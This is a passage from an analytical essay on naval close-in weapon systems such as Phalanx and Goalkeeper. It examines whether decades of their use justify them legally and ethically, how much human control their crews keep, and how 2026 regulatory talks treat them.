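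A simple calculation shows how large that number would have to be. If the gun has probability *p* of making a mistake on each friendly approach, and the approaches are independent, the chance of *n* approaches without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. A thousand friendly approaches without a mistake would therefore be good grounds for thinking only that the gun errs less than about once in 330 approaches. A ship with three helicopter flights a day would have 330 approaches in under four months.

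The real record includes accidents, but nobody can calculate an accident rate without knowing how often one could have happened. If crews switch automatic mode off whenever a helicopter is due, a year without accidents may be due more to their habits than to the gun. That record would still support the guns as navies use them now, but it would no longer do so if crews became less careful or the sea more crowded.

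Forty years of service make it unlikely that the guns regularly attack friendly aircraft. They are much weaker evidence against rare mistakes, which matter most for a weapon that can kill a helicopter crew in a couple of seconds. Crootof's argument rests on the fact that states use such weapons with little criticism, but an unsafe weapon can also escape criticism.

### What unchallenged use proves in law

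Crootof's legal argument does not depend on a safety record. A weapon is inherently unlawful if nobody can use it in a way that distinguishes lawful targets from unlawful ones, if it causes superfluous injury, or if a rule specifically bans it. A weapon with even one realistic lawful use is not inherently indiscriminate. Crootof cites the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who gives the example of inaccurate Scud missiles fired at troops in a desert without civilians.

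Phalanx passes this test easily. It fires at missiles and attacking aircraft, and Crootof adds that one can presume an attacking pilot is fit to fight, so the gun doesn't need to recognise the wounded. She thinks a commander can judge in advance whether civilian harm would be excessive in a limited area over a short time, but not on long missions or in unknown surroundings.

This is a good argument against the claim that autonomous weapons can never be lawful. It does little to show that people have enough control over the guns, since a weapon can be lawful in some uses and badly controlled in others. States also change their minds about weapons they once accepted. Militaries routinely used anti-personnel mines for decades before the 1997 treaty banning them.

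A more ambitious version of the argument appeals to customary international law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law permits or requires it. Crootof uses it against the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to an automated process. She replies that no treaty contains such a rule and that states use many weapons that would break it. But Asaro's rule is about killing people. A gun that shoots down an unmanned missile does not break it, so decades of such use are not evidence against it. Mines are a better counterexample because they do kill people, though they have a bad reputation.

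Other states' silence is also hard to interpret. A state may say nothing because it considers automatic mode lawful, because these guns have never threatened its own ships and aircraft, or because it does not know which mode a gun is in. Crootof points out that outsiders can hardly tell how autonomously a system is operating. She uses this to show that a ban would be difficult to verify, but it also weakens her appeal to the lack of criticism. Navies have been much less open about when they run the guns in automatic mode than about owning them.

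Military practice also varies. Crootof reports that when the US Army uses the Phalanx gun on land as C-RAM, an operator must approve each engagement within seconds. She suspects that this approval can be a rubber stamp, and her diagram puts C-RAM among the autonomous weapons. Still, if military practice sets the standard, this practice counts too, and it supports asking for more human involvement on land.

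### The British answer of 2014

Governments' statements about what they accept are better evidence than silence. In November 2014, the British government said that a human must still "authorise weapons release" for Phalanx. This is consistent with automatic mode only if ordering that mode counts as authorising release in advance.

If the Royal Navy fired only in manual mode, its practice would not support the case for automatic mode. More probably, the government regarded the order as authorisation, since a navy that buys a gun for attacks with seconds of warning has little reason to rule out its fastest mode. The assurance is then weaker than it sounds, because a person can "authorise" firing at an object that nobody has yet seen.

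Britain defined autonomy so narrowly that it could promise not to use autonomous weapons and still keep Phalanx. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which Crootof quotes, reserves the term for systems that understand higher-level intent and have a human level of situational understanding. It calls systems that merely follow rules "automated". No weapon came near the standard for autonomy, and Crootof concludes that the promise had minimal practical effect.

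The Ministry's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, fits the gun better. It calls for context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepts that this may consist of real-time supervision or of setting the system's operational parameters. A crew that sets speed limits and then orders automatic mode is setting those parameters. The policy comes close to Crootof's State Z, though it requires the involvement to suit the context.

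Anyone citing Britain as a precedent therefore has to choose between the 2014 answer and the 2022 policy. The 2014 answer presents human authorisation as a condition of using Phalanx, so it can't be evidence that Britain thought authorisation unnecessary. The 2022 policy is a better precedent for automatic mode, but it is a recent statement and is not based on forty years of silence.

### The American directive

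The United States has a written exception in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Autonomous weapons normally also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

A system like Phalanx can skip this senior review. In the 2023 version, the exemption applies when all of these conditions hold:

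- an operator supervises the system;
- it selects and engages materiel targets, meaning objects;
- it is used for local defence of a base or vehicle with people in it, such as a crewed ship;
- it is there to intercept time-critical attacks, which leave very little time to respond, or saturation attacks, which involve too many threats at once.

The conditions fit the ship guns so well that the drafters probably had them in mind. But the exemption covers only the extra review, and the requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review still apply. So the United States treats the guns as autonomous weapons that need less scrutiny, whereas under Britain's old definition they were not autonomous.

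The policy dates from November 2012, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records an update in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new version revised the policy without radically changing it. Two changes matter for the guns. The 2012 text let supervised systems defend crewed ships and bases as long as they did not select humans as targets, while the 2023 text refers to materiel targets instead. The 2023 text also exempts supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. These have no crew to save, so the exemption now extends somewhat beyond the case that made it so easy to accept.

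The directive does not directly support the argument from long use. Its conditions concern targets, place, purpose and supervision, much like the SIPRI and Red Cross measures, and none mentions how old a weapon is or how many navies have it. A gun designed last year could meet them. The most explicit official acceptance of the guns therefore relies on their limits.

It also makes that acceptance conditional. The 2012 version, as quoted by Crootof, says a human-supervised system must let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a supervisor cannot do this in the seconds available, the gun's place in the exempt category is doubtful. Decades of service do not prove that a supervisor can intervene in time.

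The directive's wording may soon change or may already have changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days (by 3 September) and reviewed every year after that. An article in Just Security, written while the update was pending, argued that the directive needed tighter definitions but no overhaul, partly because people routinely confuse its categories.

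### What states are willing to sign

Even someone who thinks that long use proves nothing about safety or law has to deal with Crootof's practical point. She examined earlier attempts to ban weapons, from crossbows to blinding lasers, and identified eight features that make a ban more likely to succeed:

- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering;
- it is inherently indiscriminate;
- it is ineffective;
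- other means can achieve the same military aim;
- the ban is clear and narrow;
- earlier rules cover similar weapons;
- the public and civil society are engaged;
- enough states are committed.

For autonomous weapons in general, she found that civil society engagement was the only factor clearly in favour of a ban. Most failed bans were on weapons that were very effective and that nothing else could replace. Both conditions apply fairly well to the ship guns. A navy could use short-range missiles instead, but those must react just as fast, so a ban on automatic fire would affect them too.

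This is a persuasive forecast, though Crootof acknowledges exceptions. States have banned chemical weapons, which had proved their military use, and many have given up anti-personnel mines. Campaigners also worry about what happens once a weapon is established. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urges states to start negotiating before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice". (Whether the guns have themselves helped to entrench lower standards is a separate charge.)

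A forecast of whether states would sign a treaty can help decide what the treaty should say, but it doesn't show whether a captain controls a gun. Its natural use is to justify an exemption, which would need careful wording. Crootof notes that exempting purely defensive weapons would attract more states but undermine the campaigners' aim of limiting investment in autonomy. "Defensive" is also vague enough that it could cover South Korea's SGR-A1, a robot sentry that guards a border and identifies people as targets. An exemption limited to supervised fire at objects, in defence of a crewed ship, would cover Phalanx but not the SGR-A1.

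### The Geneva talks of 2026

On 5 September 2026, government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a text that could form the basis of international rules. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that Washington sought flexibility on the exercise of human judgment. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

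Neither account mentions an exemption for anti-missile defences, but the text may still contain one. Whether it covers Phalanx depends largely on how states read its characterisation of these weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. Phalanx does this in automatic mode. A government that wanted to exclude the gun could argue that it is not "lethal" because destroying a missile kills nobody. Crootof would reject this argument because she thinks that what a weapon is programmed to hit depends on how people use it and doesn't affect whether it is autonomous.

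Russia has argued more broadly in its papers for the Geneva talks that existing, highly automated systems are not a special category in urgent need of restrictions. That position would protect the ship guns and many other systems. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were also among the states that weakened the September text. The final version drops references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and refers only to international humanitarian law, the law of war.

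Some of these cuts may weaken the case for the guns. Tying human control to the law of war resembles Crootof's floor, and it means the guns don't face a separate ethical test. But predictability is one of the main strengths of a gun that follows simple rules about speed and course. Without that criterion, the text offers less basis for treating Phalanx more leniently than a weapon whose behaviour is harder to foresee.

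The convention's review conference discussed the matter from 16 November until early on the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. This strengthens Crootof's practical point, since one government could block a rule that threatened its navy's guns.

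Under the conference's compromise, experts have two years to develop an instrument and may recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The conference's president, Julien Thöni, expects the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

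The ship guns would probably be regulated rather than banned even if states adopted the binding rules the Red Cross wants. It repeated its call for those rules after the conference, and they would still prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. A gun that fires at missiles under supervision would face restrictions, perhaps on where crews may use it and for how long. For at least the next two years, each navy will decide under the existing law of war how much control a crew keeps over Phalanx or Goalkeeper.

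## The case that the guns have lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue that routine use of air defence systems has taught people to expect very little of a human operator. Defenders of the guns can draw nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same history, treating forty years of little-contested use as a reason to distrust any definition of human control that would forbid the guns. But if Bode and Watts are right, a definition that has to let Phalanx pass starts from a standard that is already too low.

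They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. Control lacks significance when a machine's task is so fast and complicated that the operator cannot deliberate. Control has also come to mean less over the years, as militaries have handed more and more tasks to machines.

### How practice can make a norm

Bode and Watts use "norm" to mean a group's understanding of what is appropriate, which guides how the group behaves. A norm can be unwritten, and people outside the group may reject it.

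During the Second World War, a ship's gunner kept an enemy aircraft in the sights by hand, even when the gunsight corrected for the distance the aircraft would fly before the shells arrived. Supersonic aircraft and missiles left too little time to aim by hand, so designers automated more and more of the work, including the choice of target, and the operator went from controlling the weapon to watching it. This took decades, and no single upgrade forced anyone to ask whether the remaining human role was enough. Meanwhile the systems spread, and SIPRI estimates that 89 states now operate them.

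On this theory, crews, commanders and officials came to regard a smaller human role as normal by working with it, whether or not anyone intended it. This understanding took shape before the UN talks began in 2014 and has continued alongside them. States could therefore sign a treaty that requires human control while their armed forces continue to use a much weaker idea of control.

### What the catalogue records about ship guns

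Bode and Watts support the theory with detailed studies of accidents and a catalogue of 28 systems, of which 11 are short-range, 11 defend a wider area and six intercept ballistic missiles. Where they can, they give two figures for each system as rough stand-ins for human control. The first is response time, which is how long the system can take in automatic mode to engage a target after detecting it. A short response time leaves a supervisor little chance to object. The second is how many targets the system can track or engage at once, since more targets give the supervisor more to follow.

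The figures for ship weapons look bad for human control. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, report that Goalkeeper responds in five to six seconds and can track up to 30 targets. The Russian Kashtan-M, which combines guns with missiles, may need only three seconds and can reportedly engage six targets. They list no figures for the Russian AK-630M, but they cite a description of it as completely automatic and able to work without human supervision. They also name five short-range systems that respond in about six seconds, including Goalkeeper but not Phalanx.

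These numbers are less certain than they look. According to other published descriptions, Goalkeeper handles 18 targets, not 30, and some of the catalogue's figures come from manufacturers, who have reasons to advertise speed. Response time also measures how fast the machine can act, which may differ from the time a person has. A gun can detect a missile well before it comes within range, and the supervisor can use that time. Bode and Watts call their entries indicative rather than definite. They add that outsiders do not know the rules of engagement, so a system may have automatic functions that its crew rarely uses.

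Not all the upgrades reduce the human role. A later version of Phalanx added control stations where operators can identify some targets by eye. The modernised Goalkeeper detects and switches targets faster, but its new console also lets an operator track and engage fast boats by hand. The French Crotale system gained an infrared camera that can show its operator whether a contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. For ship guns, the catalogue doesn't show a steady loss of human control. Phalanx could already find and fire at targets by itself in 1980, so later upgrades had little human control left to remove.

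### Three conditions for a Phalanx operator

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control of a specific attack, besides the ability to abort it. They do not test Phalanx against each condition in turn, but public descriptions of the gun allow a rough judgement.

Functional understanding means knowing how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong. A Phalanx operator can probably meet this condition, because the gun applies a few criteria and does not use IFF, so its targeting rules are easy to learn. By comparison, the American Patriot missile system runs on more than 3.5 million lines of code. The harder part for a Phalanx operator is learning how the gun's radar behaves near land or under jamming.

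Situational understanding means knowing what is going on around the weapon. Bode and Watts want operators to have sources beyond the system's own output so that they can check its choice. A warship's Combat Information Center offers such sources, including the ship's other radars and information about which flights are due. Depending on the ship and the day, however, the person at the gun's panel may not follow these sources, or the sources may be out of date.

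Phalanx does worst on the capacity to scrutinise the machine. In automatic mode, the supervisor must notice that the gun has picked a wrong target, find evidence of the mistake and use the override before the gun fires. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate in about six seconds, though how well people do it is a question for experiments on supervision. Manual mode helps little against a fast missile, because approval then becomes a veto that the operator has hardly any time to use. Against a slow aircraft that has been in view for several minutes, manual mode could meet the condition.

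So a well-trained crew in quiet waters can probably meet the first two conditions, but can rarely meet the last one against a fast missile. Whether Phalanx passes then depends on how one combines these results.

### Adding up scores or requiring a minimum

The SIPRI and Red Cross framework allows strong controls in one group to make up for weak ones in another, and Docherty likewise judges components together. Bode and Watts object that limits on the weapon and its setting should not outweigh poor supervision, because supervision is control at the moment of use and much of the other control happens earlier. They also think the limits can fail, leaving only the operator to prevent a mistake.

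The choice of rule can change whether a use passes. In an invented example, each element gets a score from 0 to 10. A use passes under one rule if its scores add up to at least 15, and under the other only if every element scores at least 4.

| Use | Limits on the weapon | Limits on the setting | Supervision | Adding up | Minimum for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, open ocean | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19: passes | Fails |
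| Phalanx in automatic mode, busy strait | 9 | 3 | 2 | 14: fails | Fails |
| A weapon with looser limits, where a person deliberates on each target | 5 | 4 | 8 | 17: passes | Passes |

In open ocean, the gun passes under the first rule but fails under the second, with the same scores. Giving supervision more weight removes this difference only if the weight is large. If supervision has a share *a* and the other two elements split the rest equally, the gun's average is 8.5(1 − *a*) + 2*a*, which falls below the pass mark of 5 only when *a* exceeds about 0.54. Someone who thinks supervision matters twice as much as either of the other elements would give it a share of 0.5 and still pass the gun.

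Bode and Watts therefore need a minimum, not just the claim that supervision is very important. They seem to want one, since they call their three conditions prerequisites, and they also propose that international law should contain them as hard boundaries.

If the aim is only to avoid hitting the wrong things, it is hard to justify requiring a minimum level of supervision. Suppose a gun with tight limits wrongly targets a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 approaches, and its supervisor never catches the error. A weapon with looser limits makes the same error once in 100 approaches, but its supervisor catches nine errors in ten. The second weapon is much better supervised, yet it fires at friendly aircraft once in 1,000 approaches, ten times as often as the first. On these numbers, a rule that forbids the first weapon and permits the second makes people less safe.

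One reply is that nobody outside the navies knows the real numbers, so the supervisor is also a safeguard in case the limits have been overestimated. Another is that safety may not be the only aim. Someone who thinks a person must answer for each decision to use force will want a minimum of human control even over a very accurate machine. That view is respectable, but it is much more persuasive when the target is a person than when it is a missile.

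Under a strict minimum, if an operator cannot scrutinise the machine in the seconds available, automatic mode fails the test, and so does manual mode against the same missile. The gun would then fail the test in the job navies bought it for. Bode and Watts want states to open current practice to scrutiny and to pause the further spread of automation during the debate, but they do not recommend banning existing air defences. If the law adopted their conditions, though, Phalanx would probably need an exception.

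### What the accidents can show about a ship gun

Bode and Watts distrust supervision largely because of accidents. They describe these in detail, since investigators and journalists wrote so much about them. The table summarises their account of each case.

| Case | Weapon | Deaths | Who decided to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Missiles from the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the Aegis combat system | 290 | The captain, about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar |
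| British and American fighter jets, Iraq, 2003 | Patriot | 3 | For the British jet, a crew with about a minute to decide |
| Malaysia Airlines MH17, 2014 | Russian-made Buk missile system | 298 | Uncertain, as is the mode |
| Ukraine International Airlines PS752, 2020 | Russian-made Tor-M1 missile system | 176 | Probably an Iranian operator with about ten seconds |

None of these weapons is a ship gun, and only one was at sea. The catalogue mentions two accidents with Phalanx, in 1991 and 1996, but the report has no case study of either. The cases also come from a search for failures, so they can show how supervision goes wrong but not how often.

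Several of them are poor evidence against automatic fire in particular. On the Vincennes, the captain believed that the airliner was descending towards his ship, although Aegis showed it climbing. Aegis also contributed to the confusion by giving the airliner a new track number without the captain's knowledge. The old number now belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. A frigate nearby, USS Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis, and its captain judged that the contact was not behaving like a combat aircraft. The case supports Bode and Watts's claim that complicated machines can mislead their operators. But a human made the decision, and had far longer to make it than a gun crew would.

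PS752 is more awkward for them. An Iranian commander said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the program would not have classified it as one. If so, the program would have made a better decision than the person. (They also cite a description of Tor-M1's automatic mode in which it targets everything it does not recognise as friendly. In that case the program might have fired too.)

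The risk of working alone applies more to ship guns. The launcher that destroyed MH17 operated without the radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it, and the Tor-M1 crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic. Phalanx can also lack such information when it works alone, but its crew is better placed than either missile crew because a warship has other radars and people watching them.

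The guns' short range is a big difference in their favour. MH17 was flying at 33,000 feet, about 10 kilometres up, while the catalogue gives Phalanx a maximum range of 5 kilometres. Phalanx therefore could not shoot down an airliner at cruising height, however badly its crew supervised it. It could still hit an aircraft flying low and close to the ship, which is more likely to be a friendly helicopter or jet than an airliner.

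### Hawley and the Patriot crews

The Patriot cases are the most useful for judging supervision, thanks largely to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for many years. Bode and Watts rely on him heavily.

In March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery received no friend-or-foe reply from the jet, and the crew launched. The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to include a friendly jet. In early April, Patriots shot down an American F-18. These were two of the system's 11 engagements in that war.

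Hawley blames the accidents partly on misplaced confidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, officials credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put its success at under 9 per cent. The Army nevertheless trusted the automatic mode enough to cut training and use less experienced crews. The officer who made the decision about the Tornado was 22 and had just finished training. The Army knew the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but it treated this as a software problem that engineers would soon fix, and did not properly warn the crews.

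Hawley also thinks the supervisor's job is badly designed. A person who has nothing useful to do while the machine works normally will probably do poorly when it suddenly goes wrong. The job demands constant attention during long periods when nothing happens, then expert judgement within seconds. He calls it unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably under these conditions.

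Much of this probably applies to Phalanx. A sailor may watch the gun for months without seeing it engage a real missile, let alone make a mistake. A long record without accidents could even weaken supervision, because it gives the crew good reason to trust the gun. People who argue from accepted use overlook this possibility when they count the same record in the guns' favour.

Some of Hawley's findings about Patriot apply less well to ship guns. Patriot has to sort aircraft from several kinds of missile at long range, while Phalanx applies simpler criteria close to the ship. Some of the faults Hawley found also had remedies, such as experienced crews and honest warnings about known weaknesses. A navy that provides both will have better supervisors than the Army had in 2003. Bode and Watts agree that training is necessary but say it is not a panacea. They are probably right about ship guns,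 because even an expert needs time to act on what they know.

After the accidents, the US military made Patriot crews get permission from an Air Force authority before each engagement. According to Hawley, this took Patriot "out of the fight", since ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask. If a navy imposed the same rule on Phalanx, its crews would have much less time to ask.

### Has the standard fallen?

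Even if Patriot crews could not supervise their system well, separate evidence is needed to show that such practice has changed what states consider acceptable.

The best example is an American law that since 1987 has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence system uses lethal force. Nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley reports that the law has had little effect on how the Army develops and operates such systems, and that in practice a "warm body" at the console is enough to satisfy it. As the theory predicts, everyday practice has determined how little the law requires.

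There is also some evidence from the UN talks. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023, quotes an American statement to the talks that there had been "substantial State practice" with autonomous functions for decades. The statement shows a government using existing weapons as an argument while states discuss rules for new ones, but it doesn't show that the argument has changed anyone's mind.

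Other evidence suggests that the guns have not lowered the standard. The rule about asking the Air Force raised the standard for Patriot after the system's failures became public. The maker of Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition, says that operators must approve each strike and can call it off, though its officials have also claimed that the technology for fully autonomous missions more or less exists. A manufacturer would be unlikely to advertise human approval if routine use of air defences had taught everyone to accept passive supervision. The dates don't fit especially well either, because developers were already building the first loitering munitions, including Israel's Harpy, in the 1980s, when Phalanx had only just entered service. The same military pressures may have led to both kinds of weapon, without either making the other acceptable.

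Another difficulty is that "lowered" implies there was once a higher standard. A wartime gunner did more than a Phalanx operator does, but he was shooting at slower aircraft, and his methods would not have stopped a sea-skimming missile. Human involvement fell when the task changed. To show that the standard also fell, Bode and Watts would need cases where militaries accepted less control than the task allowed. Patriot in 2003 may be one, since the Army could have trained its crews better, but Phalanx is a less convincing example.

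They also treat the absence of debate as a sign of acceptance. Silence is equally weak evidence that the standard has fallen and that the guns are lawful, so neither side should rely on it much.

Watts restates the argument more cautiously in 2023. Operators "in certain situations" appear to have found it difficult to exercise deliberative control, and "on certain occasions" they appear to have lost awareness of the situation. He also accepts that outsiders generally cannot verify from public sources what role an operator played in authorising a strike, which is a considerable concession for a theory about practice. He and Bode have since extended their method to 24 loitering munitions in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023). Comparing types of weapon could help test whether low expectations spread from one type to another, but a list of technical functions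 is not enough to establish this without evidence of how crews use them.

Watts asks governments to publish more about how operators work with such weapons, and notes that the United States has already explained C-RAM at the UN talks. Navies could do the same for Phalanx and Goalkeeper by reporting how often crews use automatic mode, how often they override it and how often those overrides were correct. A low number of overrides could mean either that the gun rarely picks a wrong target or that nobody notices when it does. Records of near misses would help show which explanation is right.

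## Are the targets only objects?

Nearly everyone who accepts the guns does so partly because they fire at objects. Docherty writes that the guns target munitions, the American directive exempts supervised systems that engage materiel, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2021 exception covers only anti-materiel defence. But navies have always wanted the guns for use against aircraft too. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* lists anti-ship cruise missiles and fixed-wing aircraft as the intended targets of close-in weapon systems. Slides from 2007 by Raytheon, which now makes Phalanx, list "high speed aircraft" beside missiles in the gun's primary mission. When Phalanx entered service in 1980, nearly every aircraft that could attack a warship had a crew.

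People find the term "anti-materiel" reassuring because it suggests that nobody is inside the target. A gun that aims at jets could also be called anti-materiel, since a jet is an object, but destroying a jet may well kill the people in it. Used that broadly, the term would be nearly useless as a safeguard. Whether a gun targets only unoccupied objects depends on what its program checks before it fires.

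### What the target profile describes

The search radar measures a contact's bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude, and the program checks these against the target profile. To match, the contact must be approaching, be on course to hit the ship or still able to turn and hit it, and be moving at a speed between the two limits.

The heading test is loose enough to include some aircraft that are not flying straight at the ship. An aircraft 8 km away, on course to pass 1 km from the ship, needs to turn only about 7 degrees to hit it. Public descriptions of the gun do not give the sharpest turn its program allows for, but the program must allow for some turning because missiles can manoeuvre. A friendly jet on its way to land on a carrier may therefore count as a threat to the escort it passes.

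All three tests check how the contact moves, not what it is, who owns it or whether anyone is aboard. Motion is fairly good evidence of a missile, because few other things fly fast and low at a warship. But an attacking jet also flies that way, so one profile can cover both, and a friendly jet may do so by accident.

Navies do not normally publish the speed limits they use, so the limits in this example are invented. Four contacts fly straight at a ship: a missile at 520 knots, roughly the speed of an Exocet; a crewed jet at 480 knots; a helicopter at 130 knots; and a small propeller drone at 100 knots. The upper limit stays at 1,500 knots while the operator raises the lower one.

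| Contact | Anyone aboard? | Lower limit 90 knots | Lower limit 250 knots | Lower limit 500 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile, 520 knots | No | Target | Target | Target |
| Jet, 480 knots | Yes | Target | Target | Ignored |
| Helicopter, 130 knots | Yes | Target | Ignored | Ignored |
| Drone, 100 knots | No | Target | Ignored | Ignored |

A minimum target speed separates contacts by how fast they fly, regardless of whether anyone is aboard. A minimum of 250 knots seems sensible for missile defence because it catches the missile and spares the helicopter, but it also makes a crewed jet a target and excludes a slow, uncrewed drone. Raising the minimum to 500 knots spares the jet only while it stays below that speed, and lets slower missiles through. No setting can stop subsonic missiles and reliably spare jets, because their speeds overlap.

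After two Iraqi missiles hit USS Stark in 1987, her commander, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. According to other accounts, the gun was in standby. An industry source in Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* questioned Brindel's explanation, saying that in any mode the crew could program the system to look only for certain things, such as an object moving at the speed of a rocket.

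That is a fair answer for helicopters and slow patrol planes, but many military jets can match an Exocet's speed of about 600 miles an hour. Brindel's worry about crewed aircraft was reasonable, although his caution may have left the ship without its last defence.

The profile also uses the speed that the radar measures, which can differ from the object's real speed. Doppler radar calculates speed from the change in an echo's frequency. According to Naval Gazing, a helicopter's blades could make the first Phalanx radar measure a much faster approach than the real one. With a lower limit of 250 knots, a helicopter flying at 130 knots could have become a target. The next version, Block 1, had a new radar that fixed this.

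### Who on the ship knows what a contact is

Descriptions of Phalanx commonly say that it does not use IFF, but official confirmation is hard to find. Naval Gazing makes the claim in a footnote. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file, the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages missiles and fast aircraft, then assesses the kill. The file does not mention checking for a friendly reply, which is consistent with the claim but does not prove it. Brindel's remark is also consistent with the claim, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a military IFF system would not have marked a civilian or Iraqi aircraft as friendly either. The claim is probably true of the gun's own radar and computer.

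Other equipment on the ship does use IFF. The Ship Self-Defense System combines IFF replies with data from the ship's radars and from sensors that pick up a contact's own radio and radar signals. People in the Combat Information Center may also know the flight schedule, and they can call an aircraft by radio.

The early guns could not use any of this directly. According to NavWeaps, no version before Block 1A, introduced in the mid-1990s, worked with a ship self-defence system. For about fifteen years, a crew that recognised a friendly aircraft had to change the gun's settings, take it out of automatic mode or use the override to protect the aircraft.

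Even a ship with much better information can misidentify a crewed aircraft. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. It also fired at another F/A-18, whose pilot saw the missile pass one or two plane lengths behind. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes both incidents to several factors, and describes crews under added stress because a Houthi attack had come earlier than they expected. The weapon was a long-range missile, not Phalanx, but the accident gives reason to doubt that IFF would solve the gun's identification problem.

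### Boats, helicopters and the camera

The original Phalanx could fire at boats under manual control, but Naval Gazing describes this mode as primitive and hard to use. In the late 1990s the US Navy did not plan to fit the gun to its next destroyers. In October 2000, suicide bombers in a small boat badly damaged the destroyer USS Cole, and the Navy needed a weapon against such attacks. The Block 1B version, which had entered operational use on USS Taylor a month earlier, suited the task because it had an infrared camera and an automatic video tracker.

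In this surface mode, an operator finds a boat or slow aircraft on the camera picture, and the tracker helps keep the gun on it. The gun fires in 50-round bursts, with a pause after each to check whether the target is still a threat. At the full rate of fire, a burst lasts less than a second. Meanwhile, the search radar keeps scanning for missiles, which the gun can still engage automatically.

Boats and helicopters usually carry people, so it matters whether the gun or an operator chooses the target. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) labels the infrared tracker "man-in-the-loop", which suggests that an operator does. The U.S. Navy's fact file also suggests this, because it describes automatic engagement only for missiles and high-speed aircraft. It lists boats, helicopters and drones separately, as threats that the camera helps the gun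 to counter.

Raytheon's slides complicate this slightly, because they advertise "Man-in-the-Loop, Autonomous or Integrated Operation" for Block 1B as a whole, without tying any of these to a type of target. Most likely, autonomous operation is for missiles and fast aircraft, and an operator chooses every target in the surface mode. It is less clear whether the software prevents automatic fire at boats or navies just don't use the gun that way.

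So whether the operator or the program selects a target depends on how much time there is, not on whether anyone is aboard. In automatic mode the program selects a jet with a pilot in it, even though an operator selects a slow drone with nobody in it. This makes sense for saving the ship, since a fast target may not leave time for a person to decide. But it is a problem for anyone who accepts the guns on the understanding that a human decides whenever the target has people in it.

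### Goalkeeper and the AK-630M-2

Because Goalkeeper uses IFF, its program can rule out a friendly jet that Phalanx would treat as a target. This protects friendly crews as long as the equipment works. The British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 had given no IFF reply. Even perfect IFF would not make Goalkeeper anti-materiel, because neither missiles nor crewed enemy aircraft send a friendly reply, and the gun would still fire at both.

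Goalkeeper can engage boats as well. Off Somalia, the Dutch navy used the gun to destroy pirate boats and skiffs it had already seized. That was about as close as a weapon can get to purely anti-materiel fire, and it depended on sailors knowing that the boats were empty.

The premise that the targets are only objects is harder to apply to the Russian AK-630M-2. Its two six-barrelled 30 mm cannon together fire about 10,000 rounds a minute, and its exporter advertises it for use against personnel ashore. Some sentry guns can find soldiers by themselves, but an operator presumably has to aim this one, because a target profile based on speed and closing range would not pick out a man on a beach.

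The same mount can defend automatically against missiles or be directed by hand against people. A treaty that exempted close-in weapon systems by name would exempt the AK-630M-2 in both roles. An exemption that relies on the targets being objects therefore has to specify both the targets and the mode of operation.

### The jet that Yugiri shot down

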